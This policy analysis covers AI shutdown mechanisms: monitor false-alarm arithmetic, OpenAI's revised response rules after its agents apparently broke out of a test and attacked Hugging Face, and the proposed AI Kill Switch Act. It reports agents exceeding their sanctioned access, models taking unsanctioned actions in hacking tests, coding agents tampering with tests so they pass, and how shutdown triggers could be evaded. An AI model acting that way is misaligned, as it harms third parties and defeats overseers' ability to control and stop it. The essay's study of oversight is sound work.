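Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. Stopping at every alarm prevents 95 dangerous outcomes but causes 9,999 needless stops, so it is worthwhile only if a missed danger does more than about 105 times as much harm as a needless stop (9,999 ÷ 95). An agent that can switch off a power station easily meets that condition, but one that sorts holiday photographs probably doesn't.

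A better monitor helps mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Flagging 0.1% of harmless runs instead of 1% would cut the figure of 105 to about 10.5, while catching 99% of dangerous runs instead of 95% would cut it only to 101. The company can also make each stop less disruptive, for example by saving a run's progress so that it can resume where it left off.

Another option is to have a person review each alarm before anything stops. Suppose the reviewer makes the wrong decision one time in ten, whether the alarm is real or false. One in ten is HSE's typical error rate for operators.

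| Policy | Dangers not stopped | Needless stops | Cheapest policy if a missed danger costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop | 100 | 0 | Less than 12 times a needless stop |
| A person reviews each alarm | 14.5 | 1,000 | 12 to 947 times a needless stop |
| Stop automatically at every alarm | 5 | 9,999 | More than 947 times a needless stop |

Human review is the best policy by the table's measure over a wide range, but the table makes it look better than it is. It leaves out any harm done while the reviewer is thinking, as well as the reviewer's time, which at half an hour per alarm comes to about 5,000 hours. Reviewers may also get worse with practice. Someone who has looked at 100 of these alarms has a 39% chance of never having seen a real one, and may by then be dismissing them out of habit.

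All these figures depend heavily on how common danger is, which nobody knows in advance and varies greatly between settings. In AISI's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in about one run in five. At that rate, 96% of the same monitor's alarms would be real. An alarm during a hacking test therefore justifies stopping the system much sooner than an identical alarm from an agent that drafts letters.

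### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI changed its procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini reports that its monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In July, responders took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin stopping the runs.

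The more important change is that a run now stops unless somebody can show that the alarm was mistaken, whereas before it continued until somebody made the case for stopping it. The alert that responders let pass in June was accurate, so under the new rule they would have had to pause the run if the company had classed the alert as one of the most severe.

That proviso matters because whoever grades the alerts largely decides what gets stopped. If OpenAI applied the rule to every alarm, it might never finish a run. In the invented example, responders who could clear 90% of the false alarms within half an hour would still have to pause about 1,000 harmless runs. But if the top grade is too narrow, the rule will miss the next case like the one in June.

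OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It makes sense to let any responder pause a run, since a needless stop usually wastes only some hours of work, but to require approval for a restart from a more senior person who has seen an explanation of what went wrong. A mistaken restart can bring the danger back, as it did when OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July.

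### People or an automatic rule

OpenAI wants eventually to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as the top tier of a graded system.

An automatic rule can stop a system faster than a person can. An agent can delete a database before a person has finished reading the alert. Nobody can persuade the rule to let the system keep running, and fear of a manager's reaction won't delay it. That last advantage may be underrated, because no junior engineer has to take the blame when a rule stops an expensive run.

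An automatic shutdown rule responds only to conditions that its designers thought of. Someone who learns what triggers it can avoid the trigger, or set it off on purpose to shut down a rival's service. A person may notice that something is wrong without being able to say which rule it breaks. People can also consider what else a stop would interrupt, such as surgery in progress.

The choice between an automatic rule and a human decision need not be the same for every stop. The futures exchange's five-second pause in 2010 affected one market and ended by itself, so a mistaken pause would have done little damage. An automatic rule suits such narrow, brief and easily reversed stops. But most companies will want a person to decide whether to withdraw a model from every customer, at least until false alarms become much rarer.

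When a harm would be both very fast and very large, a person would be too slow to stop it, and an automatic stop would itself be a disaster if it were triggered by mistake. The operator can avoid this choice by not connecting the agent to anything it could destroy so quickly.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Companies currently decide for themselves when to stop a system and who may order it. On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order a stop. The House text gives this power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency.

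A company is covered if it meets three conditions. It must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. It must offer that technology to others through a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed by TechTarget, calls the revenue threshold "very, very high" and expects few companies to reach it. Personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

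Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require covered companies to maintain four abilities:

- stopping inference;
- cutting off users' access to the system;
- suspending particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky;
- shutting the system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutdown within 180 days, so companies might need to have a kill switch in place three months before the standards came out.

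Four kinds of event count as a "covered incident":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

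The last item is very broad because it requires no damage. A coding agent that makes a customer's tests pass by tampering with them is pursuing a goal nobody intended. If that happened once in a million sessions, a company with 100 million sessions a day would have 100 incidents a day to report. The department would then have the same problem as the reviewer with 10,000 alarms.

A company would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify compliance, by inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

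Under the bill, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has happened, although a credible risk is enough for the gentler measures that companies might have to be able to take. The broad definition of loss of control partly offsets this limit, because early signs of trouble may themselves count as an incident. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the power more broadly, praising the bill for letting the government act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

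A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and no answer would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force meanwhile, so a company that used its full 48 hours might wait a week after a mistaken shutdown for an answer. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no date on which an order lapses and no test that a system must pass before it restarts.

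Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine comes to $7.3 billion over a year. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene. Otherwise, a company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from the system would lose less by paying the fines than by stopping. More surprisingly, the act excuses any technical defect that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it, so a company could apparently know for four weeks that its kill switch was broken without violating the act.

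### Whether the act would have covered the July incident

The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a remedy for the problems behind two events: OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, and the government's use of an export law to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. However, it is doubtful that either event would have been a covered incident under the bill's text.

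The July break-in may not qualify as a covered incident, because covered incidents must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released.

A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the test ended when the agents got out, since Hugging Face's servers were not part of any environment OpenAI controlled. OpenAI's lawyer would answer that the exception also covers "other structured testing", a phrase without that limit, and that the agents were still working on their assigned test when they attacked. Both readings are reasonable. Congress could settle the matter by limiting the exception to conduct that stays inside the test.

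It is also unclear whether the act covers unreleased models. Broadband Breakfast reads it as covering only systems that a company offers to others, which would exclude the internal model that drove the attack. But the act defines covered technology only by development cost, and its conditions about customers and revenue are in the definition of a covered company. OpenAI might therefore qualify as a covered company because of its public products, and then owe duties for every model that cost enough to develop, including internal ones.

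Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that also took part, might not be covered by the act at first. It was new in July, so it had presumably earned nothing in the previous calendar year. If "technology" means one model version, the act would miss every new model until it had a full year of sales, which for a leading model may be most of its useful life. If it means a whole product line, the act would not have this gap. The department has to update the definitions every year and could close some of these gaps by rule.

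The reporting duty might have done more good than the power to order a stop. The internet access that staff noticed around 26 May began during training, and it is not clear that training counts as "testing". If OpenAI had treated the access as a covered incident, its report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the break-in. But the company would have had to recognise what was happening, and its own incident leaders failed to do that in July.

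Anthropic's case fits even less well. No deaths or large losses had occurred, and a model that a user tricks into helping is not clearly pursuing a goal of its own. The bill might not have given the Secretary the power to order the withdrawal, although it would have required Anthropic to be able to carry one out.

### Developers that publish their weights

A developer that only publishes its model's weights would probably fall outside the act, because offering a download is not much like running a hosted service and may not bring in $500 million. A cloud company that ran the published model for paying customers could be covered if it earned enough, and could then be ordered to stop, but the order would not affect anyone else's copy.

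When the department updates its definitions, it must consider how a developer makes its weights available, so it could later try to include developers that publish them. Including them would not enable them to stop copies that other people run. A rule that required every developer to be able to stop its model everywhere would in practice forbid publishing the weights, which is a much larger decision than the bill's title suggests. The gap will matter more with time, since OpenAI expects many other companies' models, including open ones, to match the abilities of its July agents soon.

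### Where the bill stands, and its rivals

At the end of November 2026 the bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. "It can be done in a lame duck session," he told Bloomberg Government, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats have since elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, so the proposal will have an influential sponsor in the next Congress if this one doesn't pass it.

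Representative Thomas Kean Jr., a Republican from New Jersey, introduced another federal bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, on 24 September. It would require developers to install an emergency kill switch, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Feldgoise and colleagues also list a Senate bill, S. 5417, among the recent proposals to require kill switches, and note that only some of the proposals would let officials order a company to use one.

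California came close to having such a law in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required the developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a full shutdown. This requirement went further than Lieu and Moran's bill by covering models in training, but it applied only to copies under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, promising in a statement that day to work towards a solution "adaptable to this fast-moving technology" (Governor of California, 2024).

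On 18 September 2026 Newsom revived the idea of requiring a kill switch in an executive order, described by Kuang (2026) in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order gave two state agencies until 16 November to recommend how to change the law to require a kill switch, have outsiders verify companies' safety plans, and make companies report more kinds of loss of control. The order itself did not require any company to build a switch.

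*Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists placing independent assessors inside AI companies among the proposals under study. These assessors could check that a switch works before an emergency, whereas Lieu and Moran's bill requires a check only after an order.

California published recommendations on 18 November that would let state officials order the immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The state legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

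Congress might limit what California can do. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill in the House, would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That threatens the recommendations on verification and reporting more directly than it threatens the kill switch. According to a summary that one of its sponsors released on 19 November, however, the bill would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one.

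Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure, and to interrupt them with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts the system in a safe state. The organisation using the system must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out.

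The European rule therefore leaves the decision to the people closest to the system's use. Under the American bill, officials in Washington order the developer to stop a model, perhaps for everyone, whereas under Article 14 a supervisor at one company stops one system. A supervisor can act sooner and will know what a stop would interrupt, but cannot do anything about a fault that affects every customer at once. For such faults, the European Commission has a separate power to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model.

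The European act would not have covered the July test either, because it generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market. Britain's government has rejected a proposal for a kill switch.

### Why a company may not use its switch

Lieu and Moran's bill would require companies to have a switch, report incidents and obey orders, but it would let each company decide whether to stop a system before being ordered to. DW notes that even if the bill succeeds, it will still rely on the cooperation of private companies that want to make a profit.

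A company can have good financial reasons to keep a system running even when stopping it would be better for everyone else. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stopping would cost a developer $10 million and that continuing has a 1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $50 million, so the developer should stop the system. But if it expects to pay for only a tenth of any harm, continuing costs it $5 million on average, which is less than the cost of stopping. It would stop only if it expected to pay for more than a fifth of the harm. Liability laws can change that share, but requiring the developer to have a switch does not.

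Competition makes stopping a system more expensive, since customers may move to a rival during an outage. Written commitments are meant to help, but the company that writes one usually also decides whether an event has triggered it. Days after the July incident became public, safety experts told Fortune (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026) that the models may have crossed into a risk category for which OpenAI's own policy was supposed to require a pause. OpenAI's two-week pause came only after the incident had drawn wide public attention.

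Individual employees face the same problem on a smaller scale. If an engineer stops a run that turns out to be harmless, everyone can see the losses, but stopping one that would have gone badly may leave no evidence of the harm prevented. A company that wants employees to use the stop button has to treat needless stops as a normal expense, as it does fire drills, and never penalize the person who ordered one.

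Governments can be reluctant too. Kuang reports that when several industry leaders endorsed a slowdown in September, President Donald Trump described such calls as a "conspiracy". An official appointed by a president with that view might hesitate to use an emergency power, even if the statute allowed it.

### When someone misuses the power to stop

Whoever can stop AI systems has power over everyone who depends on them. A government could use that power to punish a company for criticising it, favour a competitor or put pressure on another country. European customers already worry about such pressure after losing access to Anthropic's models in June.

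Lieu and Moran's bill provides some protection against abuse by requiring a proportionate response, consultation with two other officials, and a report to Congress. The appeal process is the weak point, because the official who issued the order also decides whether to reconsider it. The definition of loss of control is also so loose that a hostile Secretary could probably find a qualifying incident at a large company in any given week, and a court might take far longer than a week to rule against the order.

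One remedy would be to have every emergency order lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. The government could still act at once in a real emergency, and a bad order would do limited damage. A narrower definition of an incident would also help, but it would make early signs easier to miss. The time limit looks like the better safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone writing a perfect definition in advance.

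Smaller abuses are more likely. A disgruntled employee could halt a rival's project within the company, and an outsider could forge a stop order, which some models obey far too readily. A sensible company would let one person pause a single run, require two people to withdraw a model from all customers, and record both kinds of action in a log that none of these people can alter.

### Whether safety measures let a worse failure build up

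Kill switches might do harm even if everyone used them properly. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024) argues that some safety measures may increase the danger from AI. The argument rests on three assumptions: AI will fail sooner or later, a more powerful AI does more harm when it fails, and safety measures let AI become more powerful before it fails. If all three are true, those measures delay the failure but make it more harmful.

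Suppose that a system without a switch would fail early and do $1 billion of damage. With a switch, it would survive its early problems, spread into hospitals and power grids, and then do $100 billion of damage. If both failures are certain, people would be better off without the switch. But if the switch reduces the chance of the later failure to less than 1%, it is worth having. The case against the switch therefore depends heavily on the assumption that failure is inevitable, which is the hardest of the three to establish.

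The third assumption is more plausible than it may sound. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, who supports Lieu and Moran's bill partly because developers who can shut down their agents "will ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets". Beall sees this as a benefit, but it is the same process that worries Cappelen and colleagues.

A kill switch differs from measures that only make failures rarer, because it can also limit the harm when a failure happens. In the example, a switch that still worked on the stronger system might reduce the $100 billion in harm to a much smaller amount. The argument is therefore most worrying for a switch that works on today's systems, so that people come to rely on it, and then stops working on later ones without anybody noticing. The answer is to give a system more power only as far as its operators have shown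 that they can still stop it.

The argument also assumes that an early failure would prevent the later one by frightening people into stopping or at least slowing down. The July 2026 incident gives this limited support. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused training and added safeguards. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after the company disclosed its part in the incident, but training then resumed. An early failure may make people more cautious for a while, but it would harm people with no guarantee of preventing anything worse.

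Cappelen and colleagues' worry applies better to failures that people repair without learning from them. The crash of OpenAI's package store on 4 July was a small failure and an important warning, but staff repaired the store and restarted the tests. If a switch had quietly stopped the agents in June, the same thing might have happened a few months later with stronger models, unless somebody had found out why the switch was needed.

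Reporting every serious stop, including those that prevented any damage, would warn others of the danger without a disaster. Lieu and Moran's bill would partly achieve this by requiring companies to report incidents and keep the evidence, but freedom-of-information laws could not force the department to release the nonpublic information. This confidentiality may make companies franker, though their competitors will learn less from their mistakes.

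### Drills

A company that rehearses its shutdowns can answer several of these objections. Unused switches become less reliable as passwords expire, staff leave and engineers move servers. Suppose a switch has a 2% chance of breaking in any month and nobody notices until the next test. On average, it will be broken about 11% of the time if the company tests it once a year, and about 1% of the time if it tests every month.

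Lieu and Moran's bill does not require such tests, though it would be simple to add a requirement. The 30-day repair period would also make more sense if companies had to check for defects regularly, because it starts only when someone discovers one.

Testing the stop mechanism is easier than rehearsing the decision to use it, but a useful drill has to do both. The people who let OpenAI's run continue in June had the means to stop it. In a drill, responders could receive an ambiguous alert, without knowing whether it was real, and have half an hour to clear it or pause the run. The company would learn how often they stop when they should, and could replace the invented error rate of one in ten with a measured one. After a few dozen such pauses, responders might also worry less that stopping a run would hurt their careers.

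Planned drills interrupt service when nothing is wrong, and staff who expect them may mistake a real emergency for an exercise. A company can limit the disruption by starting with systems that are easy to pause, but it eventually has to include the important ones. If it won't stop its main model for ten minutes at a quiet time, with customers warned and engineers at their desks, it is unlikely to do so at a busy time because of an alarm that is probably false.
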